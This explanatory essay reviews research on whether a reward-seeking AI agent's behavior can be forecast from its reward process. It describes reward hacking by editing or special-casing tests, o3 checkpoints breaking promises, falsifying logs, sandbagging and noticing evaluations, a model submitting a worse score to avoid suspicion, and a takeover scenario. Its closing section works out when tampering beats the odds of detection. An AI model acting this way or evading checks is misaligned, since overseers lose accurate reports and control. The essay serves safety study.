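# Predicting a reward-seeking agent's behavior from its reward function

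## The claim and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a rule scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies use it heavily on language models, after first training them to predict text. Reinforcement learning might produce a reward-seeking agent, which aims at the score itself, regardless of what its designers meant the score to measure. Safety researchers mostly regard that as a defect, but anyone who knows how the score works should be able to predict much of what such an agent will do. They would lack that starting point for predicting an agent that had learned some other, unknown goal in training.

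A coding agent might be asked to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. A script then runs twenty unit tests, each of which gives the function a date and compares the output with the right answer. The agent earns a reward of 1 if all twenty pass and 0 otherwise. The agent can read the test file. It could write a real converter, which takes more care and may fail on some odd case, or a table of the twenty answers.

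Suppose the agent wants reward. The analyst reads the script, sees that it gives the same reward for a table as for a converter and that the table is the more certain way to get it, and so expects the agent to write a table. If the engineers then add secret tests on other dates, and the agent learns of this, the analyst expects it to switch to a converter before any further training.

Now suppose the agent wants something else, such as tidy code, a pleased user, or the word "passed" on the screen. Any of these could have gone along with high scores in training, and the analyst can learn little more than that from the script. An agent that likes tidy code may write the converter under both sets of tests, while one that likes the word "passed" may find some way to print it. On tasks much like the training tasks, the difference may hardly show, because training has pushed all of these agents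 towards whatever scored well. When something changes, the difference shows, and the analyst needs to know which of these things the agent wants.

### Reward, grader, episode

The reward function is the rule that assigns the number, here 1 if all twenty tests pass and 0 if not. The grader is what applies the rule, here a test script. For essays or advice, the grader may be a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human or rule-based judgments, or it may be a language model instructed to act as judge. A grader can apply the rule incorrectly. For example, a bug in the script might award 1 to a function that never ran, and the agent would then train on that incorrect reward. The reward process is everything between the agent's action and the update to its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. It includes the grader, the software that logs the scores, any penalties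 and the training algorithm.

An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. It need not match a conversation or a work session, as Mallen explains in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety research organization. If developers also train the agent to check its own work for mistakes, and score the checking separately, then the checking is an episode of its own. Several transcripts can also feed into one shared reward. Where rewards arrive at more than one point, basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

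Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The date-converting agent gets a single reward at the end, so when γ is 1, the return for each of its actions equals that reward.

### A motive and a behavior

A reward-seeker is an agent that represents its reward or its grader and chooses the actions it believes will earn reward. "Wants reward" is shorthand for this and implies nothing about feelings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses nearly the same definition and leaves open why the agent seeks reward. The agent may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The agent's belief about what the grader rewards, which can be false, is called its grader belief.

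A proxy-goal agent pursues something that correlated with reward in training. Højmark and colleagues mention the well-known case of a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

Reward hacking, by contrast, is a behavior. A model hacks when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend, whatever its motive. An exploit is a particular way of doing this, such as the table of twenty answers. A model can hack without seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" out of a narrow habit and never reasons about the reward process. A reward-seeker with a good grader may do honest work, because that is what gets rewarded. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an intermediate case,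 a model that has many hacks and a slight drive to use them but no general disposition to match. So an analyst cannot tell from a count of hacks which sort of agent a model is, although Højmark and colleagues think that sophisticated hacking across many settings makes reward-seeking more likely.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the forecasting argument runs as follows. Each premise comes with the piece of work that would test it.

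1. The agent picks the actions that it believes will earn reward. To test this, an analyst changes what the agent believes about its grader and watches whether its behavior follows.
2. The analyst knows the reward process. An audit of the grader and the training environment tests this, and the premise comes under most strain when the grader is itself a large neural network that nobody can simply read.
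3. The analyst knows which actions are open to the agent, and roughly what the agent believes each would earn. The test is to work out a forecast in advance and compare it with what the agent does. Deployment, where the agent may expect no reward at all or may be able to control it, is a harder test of the same premise.
4. Therefore the analyst can forecast the agent's actions, and can find its likely failures by searching the reward process for exploits, without waiting for the agent to reveal them.

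The claim also includes a comparison, that reward-seekers are easier to forecast than proxy-goal agents. To test it, the analyst has to try forecasting the behavior of an agent whose goal is unknown, perhaps using Mallen's behavioral selection model, a method for reasoning about which motives training would favor.

The premise about the agent's beliefs matters because the agent acts on what it believes about the grader, even when the actual script works differently. If it wrongly suspects that a person will read its code, it may write the converter even though the table would have earned the reward. An analyst who knows exactly how the grader works but has a poor grasp of the agent's beliefs will get this case wrong.

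"Reward" is ambiguous as well. The coding agent might aim at passing tests, at the score in the log, or at the number that the training algorithm finally uses. In ordinary work these coincide, but they differ if the agent discovers a bug that lets it overwrite the final number while the tests still fail. Mallen argues that an agent that wants the final number would use the bug even if the score in the log were low. The bug wouldn't help an agent that wants the tests to pass.

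### Where the idea comes from

The argument in this form is a reconstruction from the work of writers who were mostly asking a different question, whether such agents would be dangerous.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks and takes only the obvious safety precautions. Alex comes to understand its own training, including the psychology of the people who score it. Its best policy is then what Cotra calls playing the training game, which means appearing as desirable as possible to the evaluators and disregarding their intent wherever that earns more reward. For much of the essay, Cotra predicts Alex's behavior by asking what the scoring favors. If the evaluators hold a false belief, Cotra expects Alex to repeat it back to them,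 because the truth would score lower. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, Cotra expects Alex to look for whatever would sway them instead.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes between the reasons a model could have for playing that game. A schemer performs well in training in order to gain power later. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" performs well because it values the reward, where "reward" means whatever feedback signal the training process uses to compute its updates. Because this agent cares only about reward on the present episode, it has no reason to give any up for something later, and a forecaster can ignore what happens after the episode ends. A schemer's choices depend on a long-term plan, which a forecaster cannot learn from the grader.

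By January 2026 Mallen was arguing that reward-seekers belong to a broader class of agents, which Mallen calls fitness-seekers. Some of these agents might want only a high return on their current action. Others might want to be the system that the company deploys, whether or not that means high reward. Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are plausible because each has a simple goal that applies across all of training and needs no extra reasoning about distant ends. The date converter has only one reward, at the end, so an agent that wants return on the action and an agent that wants reward on the episode behave identically. An agent that wants deployment sometimes behaves differently, because it would pass up reward that might get it replaced. To predict its behavior, the analyst would need to know how the company chooses which model to release, as well as what the test script says.

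### Turner's objection

In the same month as Cotra's essay, Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputed the assumption that trained agents aim at reward. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is occupied with trash and cans, so the update strengthens whatever recognized the trash and moved the arm. The update does not strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part. Turner describes reward as chiseling habits of thought into an agent, which need not be seeking reward. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to care about pressing, and less trash would then reach the can.

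Turner argues that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. This is a reply to the obvious argument that training selects for high scores, and an agent that aims at the score should score highest. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors agents that head for red objects just as strongly as agents that want reward. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimize for it.

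Much of the disagreement is about whether reward and the things that usually accompany it ever separate during training. In Turner's example they never do. Cotra expects that they will, because human evaluators make systematic mistakes, and each mistake lets an agent that tracks the score outperform an honest one. That seems right for training on human judgments, though it does not show that the training algorithm will find such an agent.

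In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner gives reward optimization a higher probability than in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously make a system optimize reward for its own sake, and classifies the observed hacks as unintended solutions to tasks. A commenter on the essay places OpenAI's o3 model between these two descriptions, suggesting that o3's goal is to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what earned reward than to what people intended.

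Diverse training may also favor reward-seeking. A habit that helps only with mazes is strengthened only by training on mazes, but thinking about reward could be strengthened by training on sonnets as well. Turner allowed for this possibility in 2022, and *Physics of RL* explores it with a toy mathematical model in which sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking win out even from a low starting probability.

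None of this refutes the forecasting claim, which is that an analyst can predict an agent from its reward process if the agent is a reward-seeker. Turner's argument bears on how often agents are reward-seekers. That may be often enough to matter, since Højmark and colleagues found behavior growing more sensitive to grader beliefs over one training run of o3. But because the claim is conditional, an analyst who has not checked the agent's motive is not justified in making the forecast. Turner advises distrusting any reasoning from the reward-optimization premise until something else supports it, which is sound advice here. For agents that fail the check, Turner suggests working forward from the behavior that past rewards strengthened. That requires a history of the training, not just the reward function.

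### Why a predictable agent may still be dangerous

Even if every premise holds, the correct forecast may be that the agent will do something terrible. In Cotra's story, Magma eventually deploys many copies of Alex, which advance research faster than people can follow. At that stage, the best way to earn reward changes from pleasing the evaluators to seizing control of the rewards and preventing humans from taking it back. This forecast follows from the same assumption as the forecast that Alex would be polite and helpful in the laboratory.

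How close an agent comes to that point depends partly on how long its episodes are. If the agent is rewarded as soon as it has built a single training environment, Mallen thinks it is unlikely to be able to disempower anyone in time. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score. Collusion between episodes could remove the protection that short episodes provide.

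Predicting a reward-seeker's misbehavior also does not prevent it. Mallen expects reward-seekers to be noticeable before they are dangerous, but he doesn't think this is enough for safety. A company racing its competitors may knowingly deploy a misaligned model because its work is so useful. Or it may train against the warning signs until they disappear, which can produce an agent that is better at hiding its misalignment. Predictably good behavior can also be misleading, because a reward-seeker may pass an alignment test if it expects the test to reward good conduct. Højmark and colleagues warn that passing then no longer distinguishes it from an aligned model.

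Developers can use a known motive to influence a model's behavior. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes telling a model truthfully that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. A desire for score then favors no action over any other, so the model's other motives determine what it does. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that adversaries might also exploit the motive, manipulating such agents into acting against their developers, because many of them are so easy to satisfy. It also warns that the motive may not last. Reward may make little sense to an agent in deployment, and an agent that reflects on this could adopt an ambitious long-term goal and pass it to other copies through shared memory. The analyst would then be forecasting from a reward function that the agent no longer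 cares about.

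## Checking whether an agent acts on its beliefs about reward

The forecasting argument assumes that the agent does what it believes its grader rewards. Good behavior alone cannot show that this is true. If hidden tests ensure that only a real date converter earns the reward, a reward-seeker will write one, and so will an agent that wants to do what its developers intended. More tasks with equally good tests would not tell them apart. The two agents behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developers don't want, or when the reward-seeker believes it does.

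Højmark and colleagues argue that further training may also fail to correct a reward-seeker. If an agent has learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, its designers can move the coin, and the agent will score badly until training corrects it. But a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the new grader rewards will still score well after the task changes, so training won't correct it.

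An analyst can investigate a model's motive by reading its reasoning, looking for representations of the grader inside the network, or changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly.

### What a model writes about its grader

The easiest check is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer or act. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya used this check to follow o3 through reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

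During this training, which included no alignment environments, the share of alignment evaluation samples in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one environment, which pushes the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed.

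A forecast depends on which behavior the model thinks the grader rewards, and the evidence from transcripts on this is discouraging. One environment asks the model to answer a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers look power-seeking. As training went on, o3 considered more hypotheses about what this environment rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it started. The model can also be wrong about what is rewarded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model may recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions and still conclude that the test rewards obedience. An analyst who relied on the real scoring rule would wrongly predict a refusal.

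An agent's beliefs about who might look at its score can also affect its behavior. Højmark and colleagues summarize a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a report on the model's testing and safety. A model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An analyst who expected the highest available score would not have predicted this.

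Such reasoning takes work to find. A search for the word "grader" would have missed much of it in o3, which over training came to use words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. On five of the alignment evaluations, o3 also wrote "Redwood", loosely connected with deception, testing or alignment, more often than "OpenAI".

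In one toy environment, the user asks for an odd number, but metadata attached to the request shows a grader that rewards even ones. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which a late o3 checkpoint, saved near the end of capabilities training, answers with an even number. In variants of this game, the late checkpoint followed the hint about the grader more often than an early checkpoint or the o3 that OpenAI released. The late checkpoint would decode a hint written in a deliberately unreadable programming language in order to follow it, and it sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned.

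In the simpler variants, a model that sees conflicting instructions may treat the metadata as the better guide to what the person wanted. The last variant makes this innocent explanation less likely by telling the model outright that nobody wants the behavior, though a model may disbelieve what it reads in a prompt.

Critics of the metagaming study make this point more generally. A model receives only text, and to do a task well it has to work out who wrote the text and why. Whether grading is part of the task depends on what the writer intended. One person setting a programming exercise would find it odd for the model to think about marks, while another would expect it to think about what counts as a good answer. The model can only tell which person it is dealing with by reasoning about the question, and that reasoning may already count as metagaming under the definition.

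Much of the dispute concerns one transcript, in which o3 faces a benchmark question about whether a passage is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The phrase could mean several things, and o3 speculates at length about the dataset and who wrote it. Critics say any sensible person would do the same with a badly worded exam question. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves include the transcript among cases where the model's reasoning does not reveal why it acted as it did, so the two sides disagree less here than the argument suggests. The criticism is a good reason not to treat talk of graders as a sign of bad character. It is a weaker objection to using transcripts for forecasting, where such talk matters if it changes what the model does, though a transcript alone cannot show whether it does.

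### Awareness that stays unwritten

A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. On evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Safety training makes it harder to interpret the absence of metagaming from a model's written reasoning. In the log environment, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet say whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its real reasons. In another environment, which tempts the model to claim that it has finished an impossible coding task, metagaming only fell from 62.1% to 58.3%, so it seems unlikely that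 safety training removed the habit generally. In samples of ordinary use, the researchers counted only what the models wrote, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

Anthropic has looked for unwritten reasoning in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. Højmark and colleagues report the evidence from two 2026 system cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of unspoken grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information can be read from the activations. The probes showed that the model represents easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones. Both this difference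 and unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training.

A probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not be using it. To test that, Anthropic steered Fable 5 by adding or subtracting a chosen pattern in its activations while it worked. Steering against the representation of the grader changed what the model did and lowered the reward it earned in training. This is causal evidence, which is stronger than any transcript. But the reward may have fallen because steering also impaired the model's thinking about what the task requires, which overlaps heavily with thinking about what a grader wants. The drop also doesn't show what the model would do if it thought the grader wanted something different.

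### Changing what the model believes

Another criticism is that some of what looks like reward-seeking may be habit. A chatbot may have picked up certain flourishes because a judging model scored them highly in training, and it often keeps using them after a user has explained that they are off-putting. An agent pursuing the user's approval, or a judge's estimate of it, would adjust. If the flourishes are a habit, an analyst cannot predict them from what the agent now believes about reward. To tell habit from reward-seeking, the analyst has to change that belief and see whether the behavior changes.

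Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research test this with contrastive synthetic document finetuning. They train two copies of a model on invented documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then compare how the copies behave. The more closely each copy's behavior follows its implanted preference, the more reward-seeking the researchers consider the model.

Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but they give two reasons against it. First, the beliefs are false and often silly (one is that OpenAI's leadership insists on one way of writing loops), so a model that read them in a prompt would probably not believe them. Second, a capable model may recognize the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. One model in their transcripts sides with users over the stated grader because it expects the real graders to reward that. Someone who scored only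 its answer would have counted it as evidence against reward-seeking.

So the researchers plant the belief through training. For each belief, they describe a world in which it is true, and a language model turns the description into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles, papers and training manuals. The documents describe what various parties prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, since a model might imitate behavior it had read about. The researchers also leave out two parts of the standard method, a marker at the start of each document and some ordinary text mixed in with the documents, because when these were included the model could recite the implanted facts but often failed to use them.

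Most of the experiments concern choices of coding style: list comprehensions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or failing immediately. In each case, neither option is more correct than the other, so a model has no independent reason to prefer one.

Changing only the grader's preference did not work as a test. In early experiments, the researchers trained models to please one particular party, and these models shifted their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Their reasoning showed that they inferred one party's preferences from another's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to serve its users could learn what the grader likes and infer that users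 like it too.

The researchers solved this by describing two authorities with opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. If the model follows the grader, it cannot be doing so because it thinks users agree. Besides users, the researchers also tested OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as the authority opposing the grader. They matched the sets of documents for length, number and tone.

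They report the result as a log-odds gap:

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, rival wants not-f) − logit R(grader wants not-f, rival wants f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, R is the share of valid samples in which the model uses it, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A positive gap means that the model's use of the feature shifts towards the grader's preference. The logit matters for features that a model almost always or almost never uses. A style that already appears in 95% of samples can rise by only five percentage points, however strongly the grader influences the model, but its odds can still increase many times over. To avoid infinite values when a feature appears in every sample or none, the researchers add one to the count of each outcome before calculating R.

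### Trying the method on models with a known goal

Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three models whose motives they had chosen, before applying it to a model whose motive was unknown. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples came from tasks in which the three parties wanted incompatible things. For each version, they kept the runs in which the model did what the intended party wanted, and had the model rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that party as its own aim.

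On short Python tasks, the method identified the planted goal every time. In the test comparing the grader with users, the rate at which the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two sets of documents. On three other coding evaluations, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave mostly clear results, but the user-pleasing model did not. Its average gap on those three slightly favored the grader, so an analyst who didn't know how it was trained would have wrongly concluded that it aimed to please the grader.

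The researchers attribute the error to the user-pleasing model rather than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favor the grader, so training it to please users had to work against that tendency. When asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing model named users on 82% of questions, while the other two named their own party on 99% and 94%. More varied training data also reduced the error during development. This explanation is plausible, but in one of the researchers' own checks, on new tasks of the kind it had trained on, the user-pleasing model sided with users in 72% of samples, slightly more often than the other two sided with their parties. It had learned the goal well enough for those tasks, but the goal may not have carried over to others. Alternatively, the documents may bias the measurement towards graders.

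Comparing versions of a model is more reliable than judging a single version. On all four evaluations, the user-pleasing model had shifted towards users relative to the original gpt-oss-120b. A constant bias in the documents could hide a model's true preference, but it would not cause this shift.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

The comparison most relevant to forecasting tests whether a model will break a promise. The model can finish a coding task only with a restricted file-editing tool, and to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. The researchers gave documents to two copies of each o3 checkpoint. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

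The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done, concludes that an honest answer would fail the unit tests, and then breaks its promise.

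The gaps of 78 and 16 percentage points give a rough idea of what an analyst gains by knowing the grader belief. Take equal numbers of runs from the two conditions, and guess for each run whether the model will break its promise. Simple arithmetic on the published rates gives these results:

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks promise, grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap | Correct guesses without knowing the belief | Correct guesses knowing the belief |
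|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 68% | 68% |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 52% | 89% |

For the early checkpoint, the best guess is that it will keep its promise, whatever it believes. Knowing the belief only changes how sure the analyst is. For the late checkpoint, knowing the belief raises the analyst's accuracy from little better than chance to about 90%. The belief shifts the log-odds of keeping the promise by about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

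This reading is limited because the documents reverse leadership's preference along with the grader's, so the gap measures how much more the grader's preference influences the model than leadership's does. A model that gave the two equal weight might show no gap, even though its behavior depended on both. The rates of broken promises are also less reliable than the gaps between them. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its usual level, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest.

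In the environment that tempts the model to falsify a log, the implanted belief again made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint. For coding style, the researchers trained 36 separate copies of each of four checkpoints and tested them on 14 evaluations. On average, the grader's advantage over each of its rivals rose between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, while the gaps between the rivals changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise task, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

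A rising gap might just mean that later checkpoints are better at using what they have read. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the implanted facts about equally well, but the late one mentioned them more often while working. To allow for this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison using only samples in which the model's reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew. But on the ten evaluations they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, and on several it kept none, so the check alone is weak support for their interpretation.

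### Models that had learned to hack

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should also detect a difference in models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and one on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both had learned to edit the test files while training on coding tasks that rewarded only passing the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues did not help make these models, so this test is fairer than the one on models with planted goals.

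On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor for list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why the hacking versions responded more to a grader's preference about loops. Redwood's researchers separately had the impression that the gpt-oss model picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

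After the belief training, the Kimi hacker still edited test files in 13% of samples on a hackable task. The gpt-oss hacker did so in only 2%, though it often cheated by writing code that special-cased the impossible test. Kimi's higher rate of test editing makes it look like the more dedicated reward-seeker, but its beliefs about the grader are much less useful for predicting its behavior than gpt-oss's are. Some of that difference may be an artifact of the training documents, which described OpenAI's graders and leadership. These have little bearing on a model from another company.

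### How far the measurement reaches

All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family. The tasks were mostly short and simple, while the forecasts that matter most concern long projects in which an agent makes many choices. The method also works less well on longer tasks. Models that could recite an implanted fact when asked often failed to recall it in a complicated environment, and the method can't distinguish this failure from not caring about the fact.

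A null result means little. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, so if a new model shows no gap, the documents may be at fault. A large gap is more informative if the finetuning changed only the model's beliefs, but the researchers did not test this broadly. They expect that more capable models may notice an implanted belief and hide their reaction to it.

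Even a sound measurement applies only to the kind of task it was made on, so a large gap on coding benchmarks supports forecasts only about coding benchmarks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given setting. They suggest that a model might reason about graders on work that resembles its training environments but rely on simpler ideas of what pleases users in ordinary chat. This is consistent with the experience of many daily users, who rarely see these models try to satisfy a grader.

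### Offering the agent a real reward

A large gap shows that a model follows its grader, but not whether it wants reward for its own sake. Developers can investigate this with honest tests, in which they truthfully offer the agent high reward for behavior that would reveal its misalignment. For example, they might ask it to leave a certain file alone, tell it that the grader for this task will give full marks for deleting the file, and then give full marks if the agent deletes it.

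An agent that cares only about reward in the present episode should accept an offer of reward for misbehaving in view of its developers, because it doesn't care what happens after it is caught. An agent that wants influence later on should decline, since developers who see it misbehave may retrain it. But an aligned agent would also decline. Refusal is therefore consistent with both the harmless explanation and the most worrying one, and the analyst learns much only if the agent accepts.

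For the test to separate reward-seeking from scheming, the behavior has to be bad enough that a schemer would fear the consequences of showing it. The odd-and-even game may not meet this condition. One view is that it already works as an honest test, and that a model that takes the grader's number must be close to seeking reward on the episode, because a schemer would not give itself away for so little. But a schemer might see no risk in taking the number. Companies deploy models that misbehave in far worse ways, and a model that knows this could expect no consequences. The late o3 checkpoint had also had no safety training, so it had little reason to learn that looking misaligned was risky.

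The larger difficulty is getting the agent to believe the offer. Developers constantly test models with invented scenarios, some designed to catch cheating, and an offer of reward for bad behavior looks much like one of these. In one of the transcripts from Højmark and colleagues, a model identifies a stated grader preference as a trap and sides with OpenAI's leadership instead. Disbelief can also have the opposite effect. When the odd-and-even prompt warned that people would review the reasoning of any run that followed the hint, the late o3 checkpoint sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff and followed the hint anyway. When a model is this suspicious, its behavior shows the analyst how it interpreted the offer, which may differ from what the offer said.

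Developers could try to earn the agent's trust by always delivering the reward they offer. The agent would need to know that they had delivered it in the past, and the obvious way to arrange this is to make the offers during training. But a real training reward strengthens whatever the agent did to earn it. After being rewarded for accepting enough offers, the agent may accept out of habit, and its acceptance would no longer be evidence of what it originally wanted.

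### When reward is only a means

Until someone solves this problem, an agent that seeks reward as a means to something else, such as the schemer Carlsmith describes, can be mistaken for one that wants reward itself. Both have equal reason to think about their grader, so their reasoning, activations and responses to implanted beliefs could all look the same.

One result for the released o3 hints at motives beyond the score. In an environment that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model answers a set of questions after learning that a high score will prevent its deployment. The share of samples with misaligned actions, mainly deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% at the end of capabilities training to 10.8% at release. The researchers judge that concern about deployment or about losing capabilities at least partly motivated this. A forecaster who expected the model to aim for the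 highest score it could get would have been wrong about those samples. But the model may also have underperformed because it guessed that the environment rewarded a low score, which is hard to rule out because o3 speculated so freely about what its environments rewarded.

While a grader is watching and can affect what happens to an agent, developers may be able to predict the agent's behavior from what the grader appears to reward, whether the agent wants reward for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal. The predictions for these two kinds of agent differ once the grader loses that power, because the second kind then has no reason to keep earning reward. To find out in advance which kind they have, developers would need to make the agent choose between reward and the other goal, but an agent that recognizes the choice as a test can simply take the reward.

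## Working out what a reward-seeker will do

When an analyst has good evidence that an agent acts on its beliefs about reward, the forecast becomes a calculation. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, by its own estimate:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₓ P(x | a) · R(x)

Here a is an action the agent could take, and x is a possible outcome. P(x | a) is the probability the agent gives to x if it takes a, and R(x) is the reward it expects x to bring. The sum is the expected reward of one action, and "argmax" picks the action with the largest sum. The agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic every time. As Redwood Research points out for one kind of reward-seeker, training could turn most of the reasoning into habit, and the formula still applies if the resulting choices are the same.

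The analyst has four inputs to settle. It helps to take them in this order, because each answer narrows the next question.

1. Which quantity the agent is trying to increase. It could be the score in the log, the number the training algorithm finally uses, or something close to reward, such as the chance of deployment.
2. Over which episode. The agent counts the rewards that it thinks belong to the current episode and ignores whatever comes later.
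3. Which options it has. A long episode allows plans that a short one does not, and the agent can choose only among options that occur to it.
4. What it believes about each option. These beliefs can reverse a choice, as the promise-keeping experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests.

### An agent that can edit its tests

Suppose the date-converting agent can edit the test file as well as read it. As before, it earns a reward of 1 if the script reports that all the tests passed, and 0 otherwise. If it writes a real converter, it passes with probability 0.60. If it rewrites the tests to accept anything, it passes with probability 0.95 rather than 1, because a careless edit sometimes breaks the script. But a separate check detects the edit with probability d, in which case the reward is 0.

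Honest work is worth 0.60, and tampering is worth 0.95 × (1 − d). Tampering is worth more as long as d is below about 0.37. More generally, let h be the chance that honest work passes, t the chance that unnoticed tampering passes, and c the penalty if the check catches the agent. The agent then tampers while

d < (t − h) / (t + c)

With t fixed at 0.95, the threshold depends on how hard the task is and how large the penalty is:

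| Chance that honest work passes | Reward if the check catches the edit | Agent tampers while it believes d is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | −1 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 0.38 |

A penalty of 1 roughly halves the threshold, and a harder task roughly doubles it. When honest work passes only one time in five and there is no penalty, the agent tampers even if it expects the check to catch it three times in four. So an analyst should expect tampering mostly on the tasks the agent finds hardest. Without a penalty, the agent's behavior is also easier to forecast on hard tasks, because it tampers at any estimate of d from 0 to 0.78 and the analyst doesn't need to know the exact estimate.

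Suppose the check actually catches half of all edits, but the agent believes it catches one in ten. An analyst who uses the real catch rate values tampering at 0.475 and predicts an honest converter. The agent values tampering at 0.855 and edits the tests. It earns 0.475 on average, less than honest work would have earned, so its low score is no evidence that it didn't want reward. Further training on similar tasks will tend to correct the mistake, but it can't do so in advance for a check the agent has never encountered.

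Doubling the real detection rate won't affect whether the agent tampers until the agent learns of the increase. If the agent still believes that the detection rate d is 0.1, developers would need a penalty above 2.55 to deter it, and the agent would need to know about the penalty.

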